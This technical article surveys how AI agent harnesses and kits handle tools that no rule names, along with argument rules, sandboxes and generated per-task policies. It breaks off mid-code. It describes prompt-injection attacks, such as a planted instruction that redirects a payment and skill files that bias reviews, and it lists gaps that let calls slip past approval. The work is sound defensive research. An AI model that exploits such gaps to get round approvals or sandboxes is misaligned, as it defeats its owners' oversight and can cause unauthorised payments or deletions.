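An owner can't find the effective default by reading any one file. In Claude Code, it depends on the hooks, the merged rules and the permission mode that takes precedence. In OpenCode, it depends on the last rule broad enough to match a tool that no rule names, and that rule may come from the base policy, the user, a repository or a particular agent.

Subagents can have a different default from the agent that starts them. In Claude Code, a subagent of a `dontAsk` session runs in the mode its own definition specifies, though never in `bypassPermissions`. If that mode is `acceptEdits`, the subagent can edit project files that the main agent can't. In OpenCode, a custom subagent uses its own permissions and isn't limited to its parent's. It still gets the user's shared rules, so a rule that denies everything also applies to subagents if it is in the shared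 list. If the rule is listed only under one agent's name, that agent may be able to start a subagent that has the base policy's permissions.

A new release can also change the effective default even when the owner's rules stay the same. In an earlier version 2 policy, OpenCode's `explore` agent could read, search and use the web, but it had no shell access and needed approval for files outside the project. In the current version, it can run shell commands and no longer needs approval for files outside the project. Upgrading removed that prompt for users who had relied on the default, whereas an explicit `external_directory` rule would have kept it.

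## Approval settings in agent-building kits

Claude Code and OpenCode are finished products with a built-in default for tool calls that no rule covers. Developers who make their own agents usually start from a kit, a library that supplies the loop between the model and its tools. Most kits offer a way to hold a tool call until a person approves it. Their designers have to choose whether developers list the tools that need approval, which lets a forgotten tool run without approval, or the tools that don't, which makes a forgotten tool wait for a person.

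### Two ways to write the same list

LangChain, an open-source library for building agents, has human-in-the-loop middleware, code that runs between the model's reply and the tools. According to LangChain, the middleware pauses a call when the tool's name appears in a mapping called `interrupt_on`. By contrast, *Human in the Loop* from Strands Agents, a kit for Python and TypeScript, describes a handler that pauses every call except those to tools in `allowed_tools`.

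Suppose an agent has only the seven tools that the earlier ten-tool example had rules for. In the two kits, the same rules look like this:

```python
# LangChain: name the tools that pause
HumanInTheLoopMiddleware(interrupt_on={
    "write_file": True, "edit_file": True,
    "run_shell": True,  "fetch_page": True,
})

# Strands: name the tools that run
HumanInTheLoop(allowed_tools=["read_file", "search_files", "search_web"])
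```

Both versions let three tools run and hold four for approval, so a developer who tested them would find no difference. If the developer then adds a `left_click` tool and changes nothing else, the LangChain agent clicks without approval, while the Strands agent waits for a person to approve every click.

Renaming a tool has a similar effect. If an update changes `run_shell` to `shell`, LangChain's entry no longer matches the tool, and the agent runs commands without approval. Strands still requires approval, because `shell` isn't on its list of exempt tools.

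The Strands list can also work as a deny-list. An entry of `"*"` switches the handler off, and `["*", "!delete_files"]` lets every tool run except `delete_files`. The second pattern, which appears in the documentation, gives the same behaviour as LangChain.

LangChain accepts `False` in the mapping as well as `True`. A tool marked `False` runs without approval, just like a tool that isn't there, but the entry does record that somebody considered it. A developer can also build the mapping from the agent's own tool list, so that anything not on a short list of exceptions pauses:

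```python
RUNS = {"read_file", "search_files", "search_web"}
interrupt_on = {t.name: t.name not in RUNS for t in tools}
```

Now `left_click` pauses as soon as it joins `tools`. The mapping covers only the tools in that list when the program builds it.

Neither kit refuses an unnamed tool on its own. In Strands, the developer can supply the function that collects the person's answer, and a function that always returns "no" refuses everything off the list. That suits a run with nobody present, but it leaves no tools that wait for approval. In LangChain, a second piece of middleware can do the refusing, with `NAMED` holding the names of all seven tools:

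```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refuse_unnamed(request, handler):
    if request.tool_call["name"] in NAMED:
        return handler(request)
    return ToolMessage(
        content="Blocked by the owner's tool list. The action did not run.",
        tool_call_id=request.tool_call["id"], status="error")
```

### Conditions and remembered answers

Both kits let a developer cut down the number of pauses, and some of these options work badly with a mouse.

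LangChain's `when` option takes a function that checks a tool call and returns `True` to pause it or `False` to let it run. The middleware calls this function again when the agent resumes after the reviewer answers. If the function now returns `False`, the middleware ignores the answer and the tool runs, even if the reviewer rejected the call. LangChain therefore requires the function to return the same result for the same call.

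A condition on a file path meets that requirement easily, but a condition on the state of the screen may not. Suppose a developer pauses clicks for approval only while the calendar is in front. If the reviewer switches to a browser window to reject a click, the function returns `False` when it runs again, and the click goes ahead. The developer can avoid this by basing the condition on the call's arguments alone, or by saving the first result and reusing it.

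LangChain also distinguishes rejecting a call from responding to it. "Respond" is meant for tools used only to ask a person something, so the middleware passes the reviewer's words to the model as a successful result. If a reviewer responds "leave that meeting alone" to a call that would delete a meeting, the meeting stays, but the model may proceed as if it had been deleted. Developers choose which decisions a reviewer can make for each tool, so they can leave out "respond" for tools that change things.

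Strands has an optional trust mode, in which answering "t" approves the current call and all later calls to the same tool in that session. This approval is already broad for a shell tool, and for `left_click` it covers every button in every application. Strands always prompts for tools that the developer has excluded by name, as in `!left_click`, regardless of earlier answers.

### Approval set tool by tool

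In the OpenAI Agents SDK, OpenAI's kit for Python and JavaScript, approval can be set in each tool's definition rather than in a central list. The setting, `needs_approval` in Python and `needsApproval` in JavaScript, is either true or a function that decides call by call. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email tool needs approval only if the subject line contains "refund". A tool defined without the setting runs without approval. TanStack's *Tool Approval Flow* shows the same kind of flag in another JavaScript kit.

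Not every type of tool accepts the setting, and the two languages differ. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for Python, as of April 2026, names four types that do. The computer tool is not one of them, although it is in the JavaScript version's documentation:

| Type of tool | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| Function written by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Another agent used as a tool | Yes | Yes |
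| Shell on the developer's machine | Yes | Yes |
| File patches | Yes | Yes |
| Shell in OpenAI's containers | No | No |
| Mouse and keyboard (the computer tool) | Not listed | Yes |
| Tools from MCP servers | Through `require_approval` on the server | Through `requireApproval` on hosted servers |

A developer can easily leave the setting off the computer tool even where it exists. OpenAI's JavaScript guide to tools puts three local tools into one sample agent:

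```js
tools: [
  computerTool({ computer }),
  shellTool({ shell, needsApproval: true }),
  applyPatchTool({ editor, needsApproval: true }),
]
```

The agent asks for approval before it runs a command or edits a file, but not before it uses the mouse. The sample's mouse functions are empty placeholders, so the code does no harm as printed. If a developer fills them in and changes nothing else, though, the agent will need approval to edit a text file but not to click "Delete" in the calendar. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly gives cancellations, edits, shell commands and sensitive MCP actions as its examples of what approvals are for.

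Python developers have to put the check elsewhere. The SDK expects them to write the class that performs the clicks, so the class can ask a person, or refuse, before it passes a click to the operating system. OpenAI's general Python library, a separate package, now has a `ComputerToolset` that accepts a `before_action` function for checking actions before they run. In OpenAI's example, the function approves screenshots and left clicks on one particular control and returns false for anything else. The code that performs the actions repeats the policy in a single line:

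```python
double_click = drag = keypress = move = scroll = type = wait = refuse
```

This is default-deny for mouse actions. The example's click method also rechecks the control's position just before clicking, because the page may have moved after the approval.

### Approving a batch of mouse actions

When a model sends several mouse and keyboard actions in one call, the JavaScript SDK runs `needsApproval` on each action before any of them happens. If approval is needed, the SDK holds the whole call. One pending approval can therefore cover a sequence such as a move and a click, according to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide for JavaScript.

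The reviewer therefore approves the whole sequence rather than each click. The latest screenshot shows the screen before the batch starts, so if the first click opens a dialog, the second lands on something the reviewer has not seen. An approval window written for OpenAI's preview version, which returns one action per call, also needs updating to show the full `actions` list.

OpenAI gives stricter advice to developers who run the loop themselves. It tells them to stop before the first action that needs confirmation, so that the harmless actions before it can run and the reviewer sees a current screen. Developers who use the SDK can get closer to this by listing every action in the approval window and rejecting batches with more than one consequential step.

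A reviewer's "always approve" applies broadly here too, covering the whole tool for the rest of the run. The SDK stores it with the run's saved state, so it survives a pause and a restart. For the computer tool, one "always approve" allows every later click in the run, whichever application is in front.

The SDK also lets an application save a paused run and resume it later, even in a different process. An approval for an order number still refers to the same order the next morning, but a click approved at a screen position may land on a different button. A developer who allows long pauses for desktop actions should take a new screenshot on resuming and discard the approval if the screen has changed. For security testing, OpenAI recommends refusing the action if the review times out, and the same rule makes sense for clicks.

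Approval settings still apply when the main agent calls another agent as a tool. If the inner agent makes a call that needs approval, the request appears on the outer run. Approving the inner agent doesn't approve its tools, which can raise their own requests. But if one of those tools has no approval setting, it runs without approval, as it would in any other agent.

### Fallback verdicts the owner can choose

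Docker, the company known for its container software, and Zed, the code editor, both treat the fallback verdict as a setting.

Docker's agent checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. If nothing matches, the software classifies the call as "safe", "destructive" or "unknown", and the session's safety mode determines the outcome. Safe calls are shell commands on a list of harmless ones, such as `ls`, and tools with a read-only annotation. Destructive calls are commands such as `rm -rf` and tools annotated as destructive. All other calls are unknown.

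| Mode | Safe | Destructive | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strict` | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| `balanced` | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| `restricted` | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| `autonomous` | Allow | Allow | Allow |

If nobody chooses a mode, a session runs read-only tools and asks before running any others. In the ten-tool example, a mouse tool without annotations is "unknown", so the agent asks before clicking. The `restricted` mode, which Docker intends for unattended runs, refuses the click.

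Even `restricted` runs tools that no rule names if they are labeled read-only. An MCP server that wrongly labels its own tool read-only could get it past `restricted`. Owners who connect servers they don't control should write deny rules for tools they haven't reviewed, or use `strict`, which ignores the label. Docker warns that `restricted` is not a security boundary and recommends its sandbox for isolation.

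One of Docker's example configurations, for a "read-only agent", allows five reading tools and denies `write_file`, `edit_file` and `shell`. It has no rules for calendar or mouse tools, so whether the agent can use them depends on the fallback. In `restricted` mode the agent is read-only unless a tool is mislabeled, but in `autonomous` mode it can delete a meeting from the calendar.

When Docker's agent asks for confirmation, pressing A switches the session to `autonomous`, so a person who only wants to get past one prompt may remove the fallback for everything. People can't choose `restricted` from the prompt.

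An agent's configuration file can also set a mode, including `autonomous`, and the file may come from a web address or a public registry. Users can guard against this by setting a mode in their personal settings, because Docker gives their choices priority over the file's. An ask rule in the file, such as one for `git push`, doesn't guarantee a prompt. An allow rule that matches the same call overrides it, and so does the mode if the user has chosen `balanced`, `restricted` or `autonomous`. Ask rules that the user sets for a session always prompt, even in `restricted` mode, so Docker's agent can ask about some tools and refuse any that no rule names.

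Zed gets there with one settings file. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes a global default of `confirm`, `allow` or `deny`, and a default for each tool that takes precedence over it. Zed ships with `confirm`. The ten-tool rules, with refusal for anything unnamed, look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": {
    "tool_permissions": {
      "default": "deny",
      "tools": {
        "search_web": { "default": "allow" },
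        "write_file": { "default": "confirm" },
        "edit_file":  { "default": "confirm" },
        "terminal":   { "default": "confirm" },
        "fetch":      { "default": "confirm" }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

Zed's table of tools that accept these rules has no entry for reading or searching files, so the owner should check that both still work. The configuration also blocks Zed's built-in tools for deleting, moving and copying files, which the owner may not have intended.

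The table has no mouse or keyboard tool either. An MCP server can add one, under a name such as `mcp:desktop:left_click`, and the global default then applies to it. When Zed shows an approval prompt for such a tool, the user can answer for one call or for the whole tool, whereas for a shell command Zed can often save a narrower pattern. Choosing "Always" for a click tool changes that tool's default in the settings, so the choice lasts beyond the session.

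The first example in Zed's documentation sets the global default to `allow` and adds rules only for the terminal. Like OpenAI's sample, it restricts the shell but not other tools. Users who paste it in replace a default that requires approval for MCP tools with one that runs them without approval.

### A framework that rejects unmatched calls

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* explains that once a developer turns on approval, Inspect rejects any tool call that no entry in the policy covers. Inspect also blocks remote MCP servers while a policy is active, because the model provider calls their tools itself and Inspect can't approve those calls. It raises an error and doesn't send the server to the provider.

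The documentation then shows how to turn the refusal off. UK AISI notes that approving every call can be tedious, and several of its sample policies end with an entry that approves all remaining tools. One of these policies sends the computer tool's clicks and key presses to a person, which is more than the other kits' examples require. But its last entry approves everything else, so the agent can type text and drag items without asking. A safer version would approve screenshots automatically, send every other computer action to a person, and drop the last entry so that Inspect rejects unlisted tools. Inspect also treats a plain tool name as a prefix, so an entry for `bash` also covers `bash_session`, and an automatic approval written that way may cover tools that don't exist yet.

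### The kits compared

LangChain's middleware, the Strands handler and Inspect's approval mode do nothing until a developer adds them, so the table assumes that the developer has.

| Kit | Unnamed tool, as shipped | What makes it a refusal | Mouse and keyboard control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Runs | No setting in the middleware; the developer adds a check | Pauses only if the developer maps the tool |
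| Strands Agents | Waits for a person | An `ask` function that always answers "no" | Waits, like any tool off the list |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | No general setting; the developer leaves the tool out of the agent | JavaScript: `needsApproval`, with one answer per batch. Python: a check in the developer's own click code |
| Docker agent | Runs if labelled read-only, otherwise waits | `restricted` mode, except for tools labelled read-only | Follows the mode, usually as "unknown" |
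| Zed | Waits for a person | `"default": "deny"` | No built-in tool in the rules table; MCP tools follow the global default |
| Inspect | Refused | Already a refusal, unless a catch-all entry approves it | Rules can match single actions, such as clicks |

### Why a library might let unnamed tools run

The best argument for the permissive form is that the developer who uses the kit chooses the tools. An agent in the OpenAI SDK can use only the tools its developer lists. That list is already an allow-list, and approval is an extra precaution for a few of its entries.

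Pausing for approval also complicates a beginner's first program. LangChain's middleware needs somewhere to save the agent's state while it waits. In Strands, unless the developer specifies how to collect answers, the agent stops and returns an interrupt, and the calling program must show it to someone and send back the answer. If a kit paused on every tool, beginners would have to handle this before their agent could look up the weather.

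When the approval setting is on the tool itself, the person who writes a `cancel_order` function can choose the setting knowing what the function does, and a colleague reviewing the code sees the two together. If the settings are in a central list in another file, the function and its setting can be changed separately.

These arguments are strong for an agent with six handwritten functions, but much weaker once the developer connects an MCP server, because somebody else chooses the server's tools. They are also weak for computer use. Although the developer chose that tool, it can do the work of many others, including some the developer decided to leave out.

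The permissive form also makes a missing setting ambiguous. A tool without `needs_approval` may be one that the developer judged harmless or one that nobody considered, and a reviewer can't tell which from the code. Strands removes the ambiguity at the price of a prompt for every tool off the list. A kit could avoid both problems by requiring an explicit yes or no in each tool's definition, so that an omission stops the program at startup and never reaches the person who answers requests. Developers can add this to a permissive kit themselves:

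```python
DECIDED = {"read_file": "run", "run_shell": "ask"}   # one entry per tool

undecided = {t.name for t in tools} - set(DECIDED)
if undecided:
    raise SystemExit(f"No approval decision for: {sorted(undecided)}")
```

The check adds no overhead while the agent is running, and it catches `left_click` the first time someone starts the program with it. For tools from an MCP server, the program has to repeat the check each time it fetches the server's list. It should then refuse a new tool that fails the check instead of exiting, since the agent may be halfway through a task.

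## Limiting what an allowed tool may do

The startup check above makes a developer decide about every tool, but approving a tool by name doesn't restrict the arguments the agent passes to it. Suppose the ten-tool agent's payments tool is `send_money`, which takes a recipient and an amount, and the owner allows it so that the agent can pay bills. A user asks the agent to pay $100 to the company named in a bill, but another document the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send the $100 to a different account. If the model follows the planted instruction, it calls an approved tool with the right amount and the wrong recipient. The harness allows the payment because it checks only the tool's name.

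Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking. They collected tool calls that a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed during attacks in two sets of tests. They then added matching legitimate calls, calls at the wrong stage of a task, and calls that repeated an action after its approval had run out. They labelled 285 of the calls unauthorized and 227 legitimate, and tried four checks, each stricter than the one before:

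| What the harness checks | Unauthorized calls admitted, banking tests | Unauthorized calls admitted, memory-poisoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Also where the arguments came from | 84.5% | 79.6% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.2% | 39.8% |
| Also the number of uses | 6.0% | 0% |

None of the checks rejected a legitimate call. The researchers chose which kinds of call to add, so the size of each drop does not reliably show which check matters most in ordinary use. The first row still fairly measures how little the harness can determine from a tool's name. In another test, with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument checks from the complete ToolFence system raised the share of successful attacks from 5.1% to 24.0%.

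### Rules on arguments

The owner could require approval for every payment, but then someone has to check the recipient each time. A rule on arguments does part of that work by allowing a call only if its arguments meet a condition. Different kinds of argument need different matching:

| Argument | Example | How the harness matches it |
|---|---|---|
| File path | `"**/*.env" = "deny"` (Codex) | Compares the file's location with a path, a folder or a wildcard pattern |
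| Domain | `"*.example.com" = "allow"` (Codex) | Compares the host name. This pattern covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself |
| Command prefix | `prefix_rule(pattern = ["git", "push"], decision = "prompt")` (Codex) | Compares the first words of the command |
| Recipient | `send_slack_msg` only when `to` is `alice` (Progent) | Compares the value with a fixed value, a list or a pattern |

Several paths can lead to the same file, so the harness has to find the file's real location before comparing it with a rule. OpenAI's Codex rejects a project subpath that uses `..` to leave the project. If a project's `.git` entry is a pointer to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too.

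Domain rules limit where data can go, but as OpenAI notes, they don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. If anyone can open an account on an allowed site, the agent can send data to any of those accounts. Approving the site doesn't restrict the recipient, just as approving `send_money` doesn't.

Command-prefix rules, such as the Bash rules in Claude Code, match a command in its usual form but don't limit what the program can do. This works fairly well for allow rules, because a command that doesn't match gets the fallback verdict, although the rule doesn't restrict what follows the prefix. Deny rules work badly under default-allow, because a command that doesn't match will run. Prefix rules are useful for reducing approval requests and catching routine mistakes, but the operating system has to enforce limits on the program itself.

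Recipients are easier to match, because the harness can compare the exact value it is about to pass to the tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule language for this. In their notation, a rule for the payments tool could look like this:

```
allow send_money when { recipient in ["BillPay", "City Water"], amount <= 200 }
```

For each call, Progent checks the tool's forbid rules, then its allow rules. If no rule applies, it blocks the call and returns a message suggesting that the agent try other tools or arguments. It therefore refuses payments to unlisted payees, which protects the account but also stops the agent from paying a legitimate bill from a new supplier.

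### The sandbox beneath the rules

Argument rules check a tool call before it runs, and a sandbox then limits what the resulting process can do. The command to run a project's test suite may be only two words long, but it starts code that no permission rule has examined. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each file that code tries to open and applies the same limits to any programs the code starts.

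Codex sandboxes commands differently on each operating system. On macOS it uses Apple's Seatbelt. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, which restricts what a process can see, and seccomp, which restricts what it can ask the operating system to do. On Windows the sandbox is stronger if Codex can use separate low-privilege accounts and firewall rules, and weaker if it can't. If the system can't enforce the chosen limits, Codex refuses to run the command, so the sandbox also denies by default.

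Even inside a folder where commands may write, Codex keeps `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` read-only, so a command can't change the agent's own settings there. OpenAI warns that other files need similar care, including files that define build steps and scripts that run when a terminal opens. A sandboxed command can write such a file, and a person or another program may later run it outside the sandbox.

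The sandbox applies only to commands that Codex launches on the user's machine. OpenAI says that app connectors, MCP servers, computer use and commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox have their own controls. If `send_money` belongs to an MCP server, a payment is therefore limited only by the argument rules and what the bank allows that login to do.

### Codex's sandbox mode and approval policy

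Codex's sandbox mode and approval policy currently take these values:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox_mode` | `read-only` | Commands can read files but not change them |
| `sandbox_mode` | `workspace-write` | Commands can also write in the project and temporary folders, with the network off unless the owner enables it |
| `sandbox_mode` | `danger-full-access` | No sandbox |
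| `approval_policy` | `on-request` | Codex asks before, for example, a command leaves the sandbox or uses the network |
| `approval_policy` | `never` | Codex doesn't ask, and works within the sandbox's limits |
| `approval_policy` | `{ granular = { ... } }` | Codex asks about chosen categories and rejects the others |

OpenAI's sample configuration gives `read-only` as the default sandbox mode. When a user opens a folder under version control, Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request`.

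The sandbox mode affects how often the agent requests approval. With `workspace-write` and `on-request`, the agent can delete the project's source files without a request, because the command stays inside the sandbox. The two main triggers for a request under `on-request` are leaving the sandbox and using the network, and neither applies with `danger-full-access`, which has no sandbox and leaves the network open. Command rules and MCP servers can still trigger requests, but an owner who chose `on-request` expecting to review each risky command will be asked about few of them.

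Older guides mention another approval policy, `untrusted`, which automatically ran read-only commands known to be harmless and asked about others. Blake Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed it in Codex version 0.149.0, on 20 August 2026. Crosley tested the next release and found that Codex refuses to start if a settings file still contains the old value. Refusing to start is inconvenient, but much better than silently falling back to another policy.

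The usual replacement, `on-request`, is less strict in a writable project because it doesn't ask about commands inside the sandbox. Crosley suggests adding command rules set to `prompt`. OpenAI documents those rules as applying to commands outside the sandbox, so the owner should check that Codex does ask. The same release also removed Codex's built-in list of safe commands. In projects marked as untrusted, Codex now asks about every command that no rule allows.

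OpenAI is also developing permission profiles, which combine file and network rules under one name. They are still in beta. A profile for the bill-paying agent might look like this:

```toml
default_permissions = "bills"

[permissions.bills]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.bills.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.bills.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.bills.network.domains]
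"api.example.com" = "allow"
```

Commands can write in the project and reach one website, but they can't read `.env` files. The last two lines are essential because Codex gives commands full network access when a profile enables the network without any domain rules.

If any settings file that Codex loads contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex uses the older settings instead of the profile, so the `.env` rule has no effect. An administrator can prevent this with the managed setting `allowed_permission_profiles`, which makes Codex use profiles. This setting also blocks every profile not on the administrator's list, including any that a future version adds.

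For connector calls, Codex can ask for approval if the tool is labelled as having side effects, and it always asks if the tool is labelled destructive. These labels come from the server, so an owner who connects a payments tool shouldn't rely on them. OpenAI says it permits its own staff to use only the two sandboxed modes, allows network access to expected domains, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

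### Rules written for each task

A fixed list of payees won't include the next new supplier. More generally, Shi and colleagues write that a policy loose enough for every task can't stop attacks, while one that fits a single task is too strict for the others. ToolFence, Progent and ClawGuard all have a language model write new rules for each task. Zhao, Li and colleagues built ClawGuard for the agent framework OpenClaw (*ClawGuard*, 2026).

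The model writes the first rules before the agent reads any web page, email or file. It works from the user's request and, in Progent and ToolFence, the definitions of the available tools, so a planted instruction in a document can't influence what it writes. Ordinary code then checks every call against the rules. For the bill, ToolFence's rules would amount to this:

```
read_file    path       "bill.txt", from the user's request
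send_money   amount     100, from the user's request
             recipient  a value that read_file returned
             uses       1
```

ToolFence ties each sensitive argument to a source. When an agent pays a bill, the amount must equal the one in the user's request, and the recipient must appear in what the agent read from the bill. If the agent hasn't read the bill yet, ToolFence blocks the payment. It also blocks a payment to an account number from another document, and a second payment. The agent can set arguments that aren't sensitive itself.

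The three systems handle calls outside the rules differently:

| System | What the rules cover | A call that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| ClawGuard | Commands, file paths and domains | Waits for the user |
| Progent | Tools and the values of their arguments | Refused |
| ToolFence | Tools, sources of arguments, stage of the task and number of uses | Goes to a separate model, which can add a permission |

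In ClawGuard, the user sees the rules before they take effect and can edit them. In Progent, a model may propose new rules as the agent learns more. Progent applies a new policy automatically only if it allows no call that the old one refused. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied, checks this for each tool by looking for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If one exists, the change needs approval.

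If the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, for example, Progent can limit Slack messages to alice without asking for approval. A proposal to add an email tool would need approval, even if a planted instruction had misled the model into proposing it. In the tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

### Attacks stopped and work lost

All three teams tested their systems on benchmarks that measure how often an agent carries out instructions planted by an attacker. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten agent scenarios. MCPTox hides the instructions in tool descriptions, SkillInject hides them in skills (files that teach an agent a procedure), and AgentLAB spreads them over a long chain of steps.

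| System and agent model | Benchmark | Successful attacks without the system | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, GPT-4o | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| ToolFence, Qwen3-max | AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% |
| ClawGuard, GPT-5.4 | MCPTox | 35.6% | 12.8% |
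| ClawGuard, GPT-5.4 | SkillInject | 29.8% | 6.0% |

The teams used different models and test setups, so the results in the table can't be used to rank the systems. How much a system helps also depends heavily on the model. In ClawGuard's tests, GPT-5.4 resisted every AgentDojo attack even without the defense, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell for only 1.2% of the SkillInject attacks. AgentLAB's attackers refined their instructions beforehand and then kept them unchanged, so an attacker who could study ToolFence might succeed more than 29.4% of the time.

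Progent completed about as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence completed between 1.3 and 4.3 percentage points fewer, depending on the benchmark. CaMeL, an earlier system that runs the agent's plan in a restricted interpreter, completed 23.2 points fewer on AgentDojo. ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL took nearly 13 times as long.

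ToolFence's results depend on letting the rules grow during a task. When Li and colleagues fixed the rules at the start, using Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the agent completed 35.8% of its tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with the full system and 40.1% with no defence. Rules written only from the request stopped attacks but often left out a step the agent needed.

Zhao and colleagues measured how ClawGuard's approval requirement affects an agent's success on ordinary tasks. When ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval, the agent kept 87.4% of its original success rate. With up to three approvals per task, it kept 95.1%. The drop was largest on web tasks, where the agent kept only 78.5% with no approvals, because these tasks involve many different sites. The attack tests also refused every request for approval, so the security results apply to the setting that kept 87.4%. If a user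 approved requests, the agent would finish more tasks, but the user might also approve an attack. Participants in Yan's simulation often approved actions beyond the task.

### What the rules can't express

Rules on tool calls can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues describe an attacker who gets an agent to favour one product among several valid choices. Zhao and colleagues describe six SkillInject attacks that ClawGuard failed to stop, though none succeeded when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, a skill for reviewing websites included an instruction to skip the review for environmentally friendly sites and give them a high score. In another, a skill for editing documents included an instruction to remove paragraphs that mentioned terms such as "climate" or "diversity". The agent was supposed to write reviews and edit documents, so the calls looked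 normal.

Arguments that a rule leaves unrestricted create a similar gap. A rule that limits Slack messages to alice but allows any text can't keep a password out of the message. Progent also can't control what the agent tells its user. Its rules don't cover graphical interfaces, though the Progent paper suggests limiting clicks to certain applications as future work. Progent has two installation modes, and in the one that leaves the agent's code unchanged, it can't check built-in tools that don't go through an MCP server.

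Generated rules can also be wrong, and as with hand-written rules, people are likely to notice only when a rule is too narrow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and because planted instructions could cause an update to loosen those rules. The first criticism applies to all three systems. The solver check addresses the second, as long as whoever approves a broader policy judges it correctly.

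The quality of the rules depends on the model that writes them, which in ClawGuard is the agent's own model. With no approvals, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6% of its useful work and GPT-5.4 lost 8.1%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules. Weaker models also let more attacks through on suspicious skills from a public collection, because they sometimes treated harmful behaviour as part of the task.

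Correct rules can still fail if the request is compromised. The five unauthorized calls that passed all four of ToolFence's checks came from one task, in which the user's request said the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". The recipient came from the user, so checking its source couldn't expose the attack. In AgentLAB's longer attacks, text planted in several records could make a harmful step look necessary, and ToolFence's reviewing model sometimes granted permissions that were too broad.

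An owner can limit the damage with fixed rules that the rules generated for a task can't override. For example, ClawGuard always blocks access to stored credentials, whatever the task's rules allow. Progent also supports fixed rules, but its fixed allow rules override the task's rules too. If the owner adds an unconditional allow rule for `send_money`, Progent will permit payments to any recipient without checking the task's rules. Fixed allow rules should therefore cover only harmless tools, such as those that read public information.

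For payments, the owner can write a fixed rule that forbids any amount over $500. This limit holds even if the generated rules name the wrong recipient. However, it applies to each payment separately, because Progent's conditions check only the arguments of the current call, so the owner should also set a daily limit at the bank.

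## Limiting mouse and keyboard control by application and machine

The $500 limit on `send_money` applies only to that tool. If the agent also has mouse and keyboard control and the user's banking application is open, it can make a larger payment in the application, where no argument rule applies. The owner can leave mouse and keyboard control out, run it on a separate machine, or allow it on the user's own desktop with limits. Each option is riskier than the one before, so the owner should choose a riskier one only when the safer ones can't do the work.

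### Leaving the feature out

Most agents don't need computer use. Anthropic reserves it for things Claude can't reach any other way, such as native applications, simulators and tools without a programming interface. An agent that manages meetings and pays bills through MCP servers needs none of these, and permission rules can match the arguments in its calls.

Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all keep mouse and keyboard control off until someone enables or installs it, so no one has to disable it. Anthropic doesn't offer it on its Team and Enterprise plans. An employee could still connect another company's MCP server that provides the same control, so the owner should check the inventory for any tool that clicks or types.

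When a task needs a website that has no MCP server, a browser tool suits it better than mouse control, because the harness can identify which site the agent is on. Anthropic's *Desktop application* describes a browser pane in the Claude desktop app that requires approval the first time Claude acts on an external site, and each subdomain needs its own approval. In every permission mode, classifiers also review Claude's clicks and typing on external pages, and the user gets a prompt if a classifier flags an action.

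The pane has its own browser profile, without the user's saved logins. Anthropic's Chrome extension shares the login state of the user's own browser, so the same click can do much more there. A user who signs in to their calendar in the pane loses part of this protection, because Claude can then use that login to act on the calendar.

### Running it on a separate machine

An agent that tests a new desktop application has to click its buttons, but it rarely needs to do so on the user's own desktop. In a virtual machine, it can operate only the applications and accounts that the owner has put there. The harness can then let it click without approval, which makes testing much faster.

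The vendors reserve their most permissive settings for such machines, as Anthropic does with `bypassPermissions`. Cua, whose driver lets agents operate a desktop, has an `unrestricted` mode that skips its approval checks. Cua's *Set permissions* recommends it only for disposable or fully trusted machines and warns that the mode gives no protection against prompt injection.

Virtual machine software often offers shared folders and a shared clipboard, which reconnect the virtual machine to the user's computer, so the owner should turn both off. Logins also let the agent change things outside the virtual machine. If it is logged in to the user's calendar and cancels Thursday's meeting, the meeting is deleted just as it would be from the user's desktop. The owner can create a separate calendar account for the agent and share only the planning calendar with it. The provider will then refuse changes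 to any other calendar, whatever the agent clicks.

Microsoft is developing a similar separation inside Windows 11. According to Shivam, an agent would run under its own standard account, which starts with limited permissions and gets access only to what the user provides. A separate workspace would limit the agent's access to the user's desktop activity. Microsoft is also working on contained MCP servers, which would run under a separate agent account and couldn't reach the user's files, credentials or open applications without permission.

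With this arrangement, a click should have the permissions of the agent's account instead of the user's, which would remove much of the ambient authority problem. These features were still in development in October 2026. Windows already has a settings page called AI Components, but it only lists the AI models built into Windows features and lets people uninstall them. It doesn't show models that people run through other software, such as OpenClaw.

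### Tying each click to an application

Some tasks have to happen on the user's own desktop, such as reproducing a bug that appears only there. For these tasks, the user usually approves each application the agent may operate, and the harness blocks input to the rest.

A click request contains only a position, so the harness has to work out which application will receive it. For typing and key presses, it has to find the window with keyboard focus:

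```python
def check_input(call):
    if call.name in POINTER_ACTIONS:
        window = window_under(screen_point(call))
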